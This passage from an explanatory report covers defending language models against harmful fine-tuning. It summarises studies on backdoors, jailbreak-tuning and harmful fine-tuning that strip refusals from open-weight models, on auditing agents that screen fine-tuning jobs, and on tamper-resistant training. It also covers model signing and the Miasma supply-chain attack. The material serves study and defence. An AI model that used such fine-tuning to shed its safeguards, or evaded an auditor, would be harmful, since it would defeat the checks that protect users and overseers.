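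| LoRA-Patch | No | A separate adapter and a trusted base model |
| NEEDLE | Yes | Access to the weights |

### Rollback, repair or restriction

Returning to a trusted checkpoint gives the most assurance, because it doesn't depend on finding or understanding the backdoor. If the suspect part is a LoRA adapter in a separate file, deleting it restores the base model exactly. If the adapter has been merged into the weights, the team needs a copy saved before the merge. The team then has to repeat the fine-tuning with data it trusts, since the old dataset may have been the source of the problem. A rollback removes the backdoor only if the checkpoint predates it. If the pretraining text was poisoned, every later checkpoint may contain the backdoor, and the team needs a different model.

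If no trusted checkpoint exists, or the team needs to keep the fine-tuned skill, it can try to remove the backdoor and retest the model. A team that doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the removal worked, but it can plant harmless test backdoors in a copy of the model and see whether the same method removes them. It should then train the treated copy a little further on ordinary data and test again, because suppressed backdoors often came back in the Llama replication. Even if all the test backdoors disappear, the unknown one may be of a different kind and survive.

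The remaining option is to keep the model and limit what it may do. Zhang's team recommends running agents in a closed environment with as few permissions as possible, screening commands before they run, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These limits give the least assurance about the model itself, since the backdoor is still there, but they can block a malicious command whatever the trigger was. They are also worth using after a rollback or a repair. They protect much less when the harm is in the model's text, such as false advice to a customer or flawed code that someone later runs elsewhere.

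## Deciding whether outsiders may fine-tune the model

A developer can protect safeguards during its own training runs, but it also has to decide whether anyone else may train the model. To allow this, it can offer a fine-tuning service or release the weights. With a service, the developer runs the training, can inspect every example and keeps the finished model on its own computers, so it can refuse a job, filter the model's answers or withdraw the model. If it releases the weights, it can do none of these things with the copies people download.

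### Which providers offer fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues tested in 2023. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it stopped accepting them from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice, so the closure isn't evidence that the company's safety checks had failed.

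Some of the same models can still be fine-tuned elsewhere. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), Microsoft promised continued training to current customers of its Foundry platform. In May 2026 Microsoft also released reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, with gated access.

Google and Amazon also still offer fine-tuning services. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* used Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example. Customers can have Google evaluate the tuned model automatically, but they choose what to measure, and Google's example measures fluency. They still have to test the safeguards themselves. In the same month, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova models, several of Meta's Llama 3 models and one small Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

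Most of these models are older or smaller than their developers' best models. That limits the damage a successful attacker can do, because removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more capable.

### The usual checks

Providers can screen the uploaded data with a content filter, test the tuned model on harmful requests before delivering it, and monitor how people use it afterwards. Microsoft's published process, for example, stops a fine-tuning job if the data contains too much harmful content. It also tests each finished model and withholds any that gives too many harmful answers.

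Earlier experiments showed that data filters miss harmless-looking examples and that standard safety tests miss misbehaviour that appears only after a cue. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that checking data points individually has a basic limit, because items that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. Monitoring has an advantage over the other two checks because the provider sees real requests. It can also use a separate guard model whose weights the customer's training doesn't change.

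### Auditing agents

A more thorough check is to have an AI agent investigate the whole fine-tuning job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent could read examples, question both models and run a standard set of 330 harmful requests. In some versions it could also adapt those requests to patterns it found in the data, ask other models to summarise the whole dataset, or write and run code.

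The researchers tested it on 13 models that they had trained through OpenAI's service. They trained eight using published attacks, including backdoors, insecure code, coded messages and a small amount of harmful data hidden in a harmless set. They trained the other five on harmless data. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones.

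| What the agent could do | Harmful jobs caught with no false alarms | Harmful jobs caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run the standard requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Read training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Read examples and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, and adapt the standard requests to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of this, with summaries of the data and code | 6.2% | 56.2% |
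| Review ten audits that read examples and questioned both models | 49.4% | 50.7% |

Adapting the requests made the biggest difference. An agent that notices an odd instruction in the training data can try the same instruction on the finished model, which a fixed test can't do. The summaries helped the agent find the small amount of hidden harmful data, which it would probably miss if it read only a few examples. The models that had picked up misbehaviour through subliminal learning were the hardest to detect.

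The 1% false-positive rate is very uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits. With all the tools, one audit of a harmless job gave a score of 9. Setting the threshold at 9 caught 90 of the 160 audits of harmful jobs, while raising it to 10 to avoid the false alarm caught only ten. Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be consistent with a true rate of almost 5%. They weren't independent, since they covered only five harmless jobs, and a real service would receive a much wider variety of jobs.

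Even a true rate of 1% would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100,000 jobs, 100 of them harmful, and its auditor catches half of the harmful ones. It flags 50 harmful jobs and 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. The share of flags that are right is

50 / (50 + 999) ≈ 4.8%

So about 95% of the flagged customers have done nothing wrong, and 50 harmful jobs still get through.

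A provider therefore shouldn't close an account because of one flag. But an audit that narrows 100,000 jobs to 1,049 is still useful, because one person could review those in about 13 weeks at half an hour each.

Some of the false alarms may deserve attention anyway. Egler and colleagues found that a model trained on harmless Kashmiri text occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very usefully. The customer hadn't attacked the model, but its safeguards had weakened, and the provider could offer to repair them instead of rejecting the job.

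A determined attacker can also submit several jobs. If the auditor has a 50% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. The auditor is equally likely to catch at least one, so a provider that checks customers' identities and links their accounts can stop the attacker from using the job that passed. The researchers' attempts to distract the auditing agent failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker could succeed.

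### TamperBench

None of these checks applies once a model's weights are released. How well its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train or edit them away (its tamper resistance) then depends entirely on the model itself.

The largest comparison so far is by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, the study behind the University of Waterloo's warning about open models. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. The study covered nine kinds of tampering:

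- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless data (two kinds);
- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful data, and harmful training in several languages (three kinds);
- jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful data with a trigger, a writing style or a prompt designed to get past refusals (three kinds);
- changes to the model's internal activity while it answers, with no change to the weights (one kind).

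For each pair of model and method, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings. StrongREJECT rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing. The researchers then picked the most harmful result from the runs in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test.

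The cap keeps broken models from counting as successes. Without it, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B picked one whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Even with the cap, the worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Choosing the best of so many runs probably inflates these figures a little, but a real attacker can also try many runs and choose the best.

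One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective method for 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker would lose little by using the simplest methods. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reported that training on a single prompt was enough to remove the safeguards of 15 models.

The five added defences achieved little. The best result came from TAR, which simulates attacks during training and lowered Llama's worst-case score by 0.12. But few people would want to use the TAR model, because it lost so much ability. Before any tampering, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that gap came from not following the required answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

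The researchers then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and again none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving ability. They also tried a weaker attack, a short run with only 2% harmful data. Tuning the settings of one defence, Booster, lowered the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in Llama-3-8B. Protection against such weak attacks is more useful to a fine-tuning service than to someone releasing weights, because a service can limit the length of a run and remove most of the openly harmful data.

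The study tested only two larger models, in a smaller set of tests, and they were no safer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after harmful LoRA training, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The study also covered only safeguards that work by refusal, so its results don't apply to a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

### How tamper-resistant training works

Ordinary safety training makes a model refuse as it stands. Tamper-resistant training tries to make it keep refusing after someone else has changed it, or become useless if it stops. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sort 15 such methods into four types. The most general type minimises

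L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

L_align is the usual loss for keeping the model safe and useful. θ′ is the model's weights after a simulated attack on θ, and R penalises behaviour the developer doesn't want from the attacked model. R can penalise harmful answers, so that the attack fails, or competent answers to ordinary questions, so that the attack succeeds but ruins the model. λ sets how much the penalty counts.

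| What the developer trains into the model | What has to stay true after release |
|---|---|
| Refusals that survive small shifts in the weights or activations | The attacker doesn't move the weights far |
| Activity on harmful text that resembles random noise | The attacker can't rebuild the missing information |
| The desired behaviour after a simulated attack | The real attack resembles the simulated one |
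| A link that makes harmful training damage general ability | The link survives the training |

The developer has to finish this work before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train. A test can make the protection look better than it is. Suppose a defence makes the harmful loss almost flat around the released weights. The slope of the loss is 0.1 until the weights have moved a distance of 1, and 1.0 after that. Each training step moves the weights by 0.01 times the slope.

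| Training steps | Distance moved | Fall in harmful loss |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 1,300 | 4.0 | 3.10 |

A researcher who stopped after 1,000 steps would report an excellent defence, but 300 more steps would defeat it. An attacker who made each step ten times larger would reach the edge of the flat region after 100 steps. Real models have billions of weights, and Zloczower and colleagues present this kind of flat region as only one way a defence could work.

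### What happens under longer training

To test this, they applied six of the defences separately to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. They did this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with 600 questions from four standard tests.

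All 72 defended models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, but the rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so their size is more informative than the fact that every model got worse. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the training data, at about the same point as in the undefended model, so many of the defences did little to delay it.

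The results varied more on the other models. These are four cases at the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, at release and at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.013 → 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | never above 0.069 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

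Vaccine, which trains a model to refuse despite shifted activations, failed completely here, since the attacker ended up with a model that was both more harmful and more capable. With CTRAP, which is meant to make harmful training ruin the model, the attacked model lost only seven points of ability. With VAA, which trains refusals to survive changes in the weights, the attack on Qwen did ruin the model's ability, leaving it close to guessing.

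VAA on Zephyr is the only real success, but the defence reduced the model's general ability from 66.4% to 42.5% before release. A developer would have to accept that loss for every honest user. Zloczower and colleagues can't say whether the defence would survive even longer training. They ran each combination once and tested no method of the type that turns harmful activity into noise.

An earlier study found that TAR and another defence were fragile even without longer training. Changing the random seed or the training software was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

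### Simulating a longer attack

If short simulated attacks give short protection, a developer can simulate longer ones. This takes too much computing if the developer has to run a fresh attack for every step of safety training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each simulated attack many times:

1. Train a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps, and record the total change in its weights, δ.
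2. Go back to the model as it was before the attack, and give it 1,000 steps of safety training with the loss αL_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L_safe(θ).
3. Repeat both steps 15 times, with a new δ each time.

L_safe is the loss on safe answers. The first term trains the model to refuse even after the attack has shifted its weights, and the second trains it to refuse with its current weights. The two terms have equal weight. Each δ is reused for 1,000 steps of safety training, so one round needs 300 steps of simulated attack instead of 300,000.

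In the main test, an attacker fully fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. PATCHER's simulated attacks had used other examples from the first harmful dataset in this table, but none from the other two:

| Attacker's harmful data | Attack success on AdvBench: ordinary safety training | Attack success on AdvBench: PATCHER |
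|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% |

These are averages over five seeds. The gain on the first dataset is large, and the model learned mathematics no worse. The gain on the last is small, and an attacker can choose data that the developer didn't expect. Vaccine and TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all three rows, which fits the poor results of such methods in TamperBench.

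PATCHER took 2.25 hours, or 1.55 hours when the attack and defence ran in parallel on separate processors, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 steps to 300 made the defence much stronger, but lengthening it further helped less.

The paper's theory helps explain both the gain and its limit. During safety training, the developer uses an estimate of the direction that would best protect the model against the real attack. For small steps, the relative error of this estimate is at most about

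η[M₁T_real + M₂G(T_real − T_sim)]

T_real and T_sim are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, and η is the step size. M₁ and M₂ measure how quickly the gradients on harmful and safe data change, and G limits how large one gradient can be compared with the other. If M₁, M₂ and G are all 1, a real attack of 2,000 steps and a simulated one of 300 give a limit of 3,700η. Simulating all 2,000 steps reduces the limit to 2,000η, but if the attacker trains for 20,000 steps and the simulation stays at 2,000, it rises to 38,000η.

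A longer simulation reduces only the second term, while the first grows with the length of the real attack whatever the developer does. The formula gives only an upper limit, and in the experiments a 300-step simulation offered some protection against a 2,000-step attack. Still, the attacker chooses T_real after seeing the model. PATCHER's protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and its main test used 200 harmful examples, far fewer than the 9,000 that Zloczower and colleagues used. Running PATCHER through their longer test would show whether it does more than delay an attack.

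### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that the model can provide little dangerous information even after its refusals are gone. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text about dangerous biology and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. The models had much less knowledge of the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

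This is a far harder test than most of the refusal defences have passed. It also makes sense that the protection would last longer, because a few examples can undo refusals, whereas an attacker facing a filtered model has to collect the missing material and train the model on it. However, filtered models need the same outside testing as other tamper defences, whose developers have often reported resistance to thousands of training steps when other researchers found resistance to only several hundred, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite.

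Filtering also has limits that more testing won't remove. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so an agent with a search engine might find what the pretraining data lacked. The method suits specialised knowledge that few honest users need. It suits hacking less well, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. It also can't stop a model from writing threats or fraudulent emails, which require only ordinary language. Developers must decide to filter before pretraining starts, so filtering can't help a developer deciding whether to release a finished model.

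### Estimating the worst case before release

Since refusals are easy to remove, a developer deciding whether to release a model should ask what it could do without them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues describe how they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it could run code.

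The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had judged below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capability available from open models, but did not substantially advance it. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

Another developer could follow much the same procedure:

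1. Choose the harms that would justify withholding the model, and decide in advance what level of capability would do so.
2. Train a copy to stop refusing, and check that its general ability is intact.
3. Train that copy to be as capable as possible in each dangerous field, with the tools and at least the budget that a serious attacker would have.
4. Give the best open model already available the same training.
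5. Compare the two copies with each other and with the limit from step 1.

Suppose the limit is 70 points on a test of dangerous biology. The new model scores 20 before the worst-case training, because it refuses most questions, and 58 after it. The best existing open model scores 40 without special training and 55 with it. Testing the new model only before this training would make the release look far safer than it is. The fair comparison is 58 with 55, both below the limit, because attackers can train the existing model too. Comparing 58 with 40 would overstate the added risk.

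The fixed limit matters because the existing models used for comparison can become more capable over time. If each developer in turn releases a model that scores three points higher than the last, each increase looks minor, but five releases raise the score from 55 to 70.

The result also depends on how skilled the developer's own attackers are. A team that works for a month may miss a method that someone else finds two years later, when tools are better and the weights are still available. A score just under the limit is therefore weak support for releasing the model. Developers can make the test more reliable by bringing in outside experts and by training until the score stops rising.

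### The case for openness

Releasing weights has benefits that a fine-tuning service can't match. Much of the research on refusal directions, hidden triggers and repairs depended on open weights, because nobody can measure a model's activations or compare its weights through a chat window. A hospital can fine-tune an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Users can also keep using a downloaded checkpoint they have tested for as long as they have a copy, whereas a customer whose fine-tuned GPT-4.1 stops working in January 2027 has to move to another model and repeat the tests.

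Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that danger should be measured by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools, such as search engines. This is a convincing argument for releasing a model similar to those already available. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that don't refuse harmful requests, so withholding one more of the same ability would prevent very little harm and deny honest users all of its benefits.

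The argument is weaker for a model that would clearly be the most capable open one in a dangerous field. Given the TamperBench results, someone would probably remove its refusals soon after release, and no existing model would already offer the same help. Withholding the weights might only delay access to that help, since Hossain and colleagues put the gap between the best open and closed models at several months. The delay could still be worthwhile if other people can use it to fix vulnerable software or prepare for the new capability.

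An undecided developer could first offer fine-tuning as a service to a few known customers, watch what they try to do with it, and repeat the worst-case test as training methods improve. It can still release the weights later if the results are reassuring.

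## Records, signatures and legal responsibility

Someone who receives a fine-tuned model can repeat its safety tests but can't tell from the weights which data went into it or who approved the run. The people who train the model have to record both at the time. They will need the same records if they have to undo the run.

### What to keep for each run

People reuse file names, so the record needs a hash to identify each file exactly. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so two people who get the same hash can be practically certain they have the same file.

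This is a record for the invented shop whose suppliers and contributors appeared in the inventory of entry points. The hashes are shortened.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Customer-service assistant, run 7, 12 October 2026; LoRA adapter |
| Starting checkpoint | Public merge of two fine-tunes, downloaded 2 September; hash 9f2c…; no developer's signature; data behind both fine-tunes unknown |
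| Data | 2,000 exchanges from the shop's chats, version 4; 4,000 from a public collection, version of 1 September, with contributor labels; 300 refusals; 300 harmless requests that sound alarming; a hash for each file |
| Changes to the data | Names and addresses removed from chats; public exchanges rewritten by a larger model (exact version on file) |
| Examples planned and used | 6,600 planned, 6,588 used; 12 duplicates removed |
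| Code and settings | Code version 41be…; full settings file; three random seeds, with the first chosen for release in advance |
| Approval | Requested by the training engineer; data and test limits approved on 9 October by a colleague outside the team |
| Harmful answers, general test | 2.0% before, 2.6% after, on 1,500 prompts; plausible change −0.5 to 1.7 points; limit 2 |
| Harmful answers, fraud and customers' data | 1.0% before, 1.5% after, on 600 prompts; plausible change −0.8 to 1.8 points; limit 2 |
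| Refusals of harmless requests | 4.0% before, 5.0% after, on 500 prompts; plausible change −1.6 to 3.6 points; limit 4 |
| Trigger search | One method, nothing found; the same method found 7 of 10 test backdoors planted in copies |
| Result | Adapter hash c07a…; signed by the shop |
| Rollback | Base model and run 6 adapter in separate storage; trial restoration on 14 October, hashes matched |

The word "unknown" belongs in the record because a later reviewer might otherwise assume somebody had checked the older data. Comparing the planned examples with those used would reveal a safety dataset left out by mistake. The trial restoration is also worthwhile, since a team that has never restored its backup doesn't know whether the backup works.

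If the shop keeps the exact dataset, a reviewer can also run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, as Banerjee suggests. This could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. It would take a lot of computing for a pretraining dataset but very little for 6,588 examples. The reviewer may need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and the test works only if nobody has altered the stored data. It would also probably miss a backdoor inherited with the starting checkpoint, because its trigger may not occur in the shop's data.

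### How signing works

A hash is no protection against an intruder who can edit both the model and the record, because they can replace the weights and write in the new hash. A digital signature ties the hash to a secret that the intruder doesn't have:

1. The developer calculates a hash for every file in the model and lists them in a manifest.
2. The developer calculates the manifest's own hash and combines it with a private key to produce the signature.
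3. The developer publishes the model, the manifest and the signature, along with a public key that matches the private one.
4. The recipient recalculates the hashes and uses the public key to check that the signature fits the manifest.
5. The recipient confirms from a separate source that the public key really belongs to the developer. Without this step, an impostor could sign a model with their own key.

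RSA, a widely used signature method, relies on remainders. Suppose the manifest's hash is 5, the private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The developer raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. Anyone can then raise 14 to the 3rd power and divide by 33 to get back to 5:

5⁷ mod 33 = 14

14³ mod 33 = 5

If someone changes the model and its hash becomes 6, the signature still yields 5, so the check fails. They would need the private key to sign the new hash. They could easily work out that key from numbers this small, so real keys are hundreds of digits long.

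A signature on finished weights doesn't show how the developer made them. For that, a developer can use build provenance, a signed record of how a file came to exist. A widely used framework for such records in ordinary software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Applied to a training run, the process could go like this:

1. An automated service starts from an approved version of the training code and fetches the checkpoint and the data.
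2. The service records the hash of each input and, at the end, the hash of the new weights.
3. It proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a signing certificate that expires within minutes. Nobody then has to store a long-lived key that a thief could copy.
4. It signs the record and enters the signature in a public log, where a later substitution would be visible.
5. The recipient checks the signature and compares the recorded inputs with the approved ones.

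Banerjee also recommends regularly checking the weights in use against a reference hash. Someone with access to the servers could otherwise swap in a poisoned model after a clean training run.

None of this shows that the training data was clean. If a contributor slipped 100 poisoned examples into the public collection before the shop downloaded it, every hash would match and every signature would be valid. A valid signature is evidence that the named issuer, or at least someone who controlled the issuer's key, signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

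### Miasma: valid provenance on malicious software

A 2026 attack on ordinary software showed how much this limit can matter. Red Hat, a software company, reports in *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) that the attackers took over a GitHub account through a malicious code-editor extension. On 29 May they used the account to add malicious code to packages that Red Hat maintained. The project's own automated workflow then published 32 malicious packages in more than 90 versions. Microsoft (2026) found that the packages carried authentic provenance signatures. Once installed, the code, which the attackers called Miasma, stole passwords and access keys and tried to spread to other packages.

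The provenance was accurate. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that Red Hat's workflow had built the packages, but from changes that had bypassed code review. A recipient who checked only the signature would have accepted them, while one who also required proof that a second person had reviewed the source might have rejected them. This is a good reason to keep approvals in the audit record.

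Microsoft also describes "forged" provenance at a later stage, when the malware republished other packages with provenance it had generated itself. Red Hat found no affected products and closed the incident on 17 June. Before Miasma, attackers had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages with valid provenance on 11 May, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*.

These attacks targeted software rather than model weights, but that software can include training code. When Miasma reached Microsoft's projects on 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 of the company's repositories, including one named "llm-fine-tuning", according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. This doesn't show that anyone had altered the training code in that repository. A poisoned dataset with valid provenance would be harder to deal with than a malicious package, because investigators can usually find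 malicious code by reading it.

### Government guidance

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), published by NIST, the US government's standards institute, provides a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It classifies them by what the attacker wants to damage (availability, integrity or privacy), what access the attacker has, and how much the attacker knows about the training. For generative models, it covers supply-chain attacks, prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents. According to a summary by the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, the taxonomy pairs each category with countermeasures and their limitations. NIST corrected the file in April 2025 and noted another error in June, so a record that cites it should give the version. The taxonomy is useful for planning against poisoning and backdoors, but it does not fit accidental safety drift, which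 involves no attacker.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published more practical advice in *AI Data Security*. It recommends tracking where data came from, storing it securely and using digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions. It concentrates on the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift (change over time in the data a system receives, not in its safeguards). The shop's record follows much of this advice, but the shop signs only the finished adapter and should also sign each dataset version.

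The NSA and its partners have since extended the advice beyond data. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* lists models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services among the things an organisation now has to assess.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the organisation that develops it and puts it on the European market. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Act, fine-tuning can create a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who did the fine-tuning becomes its provider.

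The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines that July. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As an indication, the Commission uses this test:

C_mod > C_orig / 3

C_mod is the computing used for the modification, and C_orig is the computing used to train the original model, both counted in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). If the modifier can't find out or estimate C_orig, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

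A modifier above the limit has to document only the modification and the new data, and a good audit record would already cover most of this. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

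### Does the compute threshold track safety?

Small training runs fall far below the limit. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, so a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 examples of 500 tokens each, repeated ten times, processes 500,000 tokens and takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the limit.

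The one-third threshold is a very poor measure of whether safeguards have changed. Ten examples, or even a single prompt, have been enough to remove a model's safeguards, and the study of 100 models found large changes in safety after harmless fine-tuning. The training rounds that produced most of Olmo 3's refusals took about a fifth as long as its earlier training. If time is a fair guide to computing, a company could redo a model's entire safety training without reaching the threshold.

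The Commission had other aims in setting the limit, including letting most developers build on existing models without a provider's paperwork. A training run above the limit will probably use a lot of new data and change what the model can do, so new documentation and a new copyright policy make sense. The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing, so a fixed limit would treat models of different sizes unequally. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present and says its approach may change.

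These are good reasons to spare a small firm from writing a provider's documentation, but they don't make small modifications safe. The Commission also reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is doubtful. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no way to set limits in advance on how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon.

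Responsibility for modifications below the limit is also unclear. The law firm Orrick argues in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that it implicitly stays with the original provider. The original provider of an open-weight model may never hear of the change. The Commission notes that, with a fine-tuning service, control over the weights may help determine who counts as the modifier, so the service's operator could be responsible.

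Measuring behaviour directly would be more relevant than counting FLOP, but it depends on which behaviour the regulator measures. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to score the original and modified models on several capabilities and add up the differences:

d = Σ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

Cₒ,ᵢ is the original model's score on capability i, and Cₐ,ᵢ is the altered model's. If fine-tuning removes every refusal but leaves the capabilities unchanged, d is zero, so this test would not detect the change either. The researchers recognise that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave a measure of tendencies to future work.

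Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, would first require original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications, then add targeted duties for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The first requirement suits fine-tuning services much better than released weights, which the original developer can no longer protect. A regulator could instead ask modifiers for safety results from before and after fine-tuning, as in the shop's record. These results would reflect the actual risk more closely, but the regulator would have to trust the modifiers' own tests or repeat them for very many models.

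Even a tiny fine-tune can create legal duties if the model is part of a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants. The test under the Act is whether an unplanned change affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the shop retrained its assistant to rank applicants for its own jobs, it should check the high-risk rules, even though its training run would be far below the compute threshold. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.
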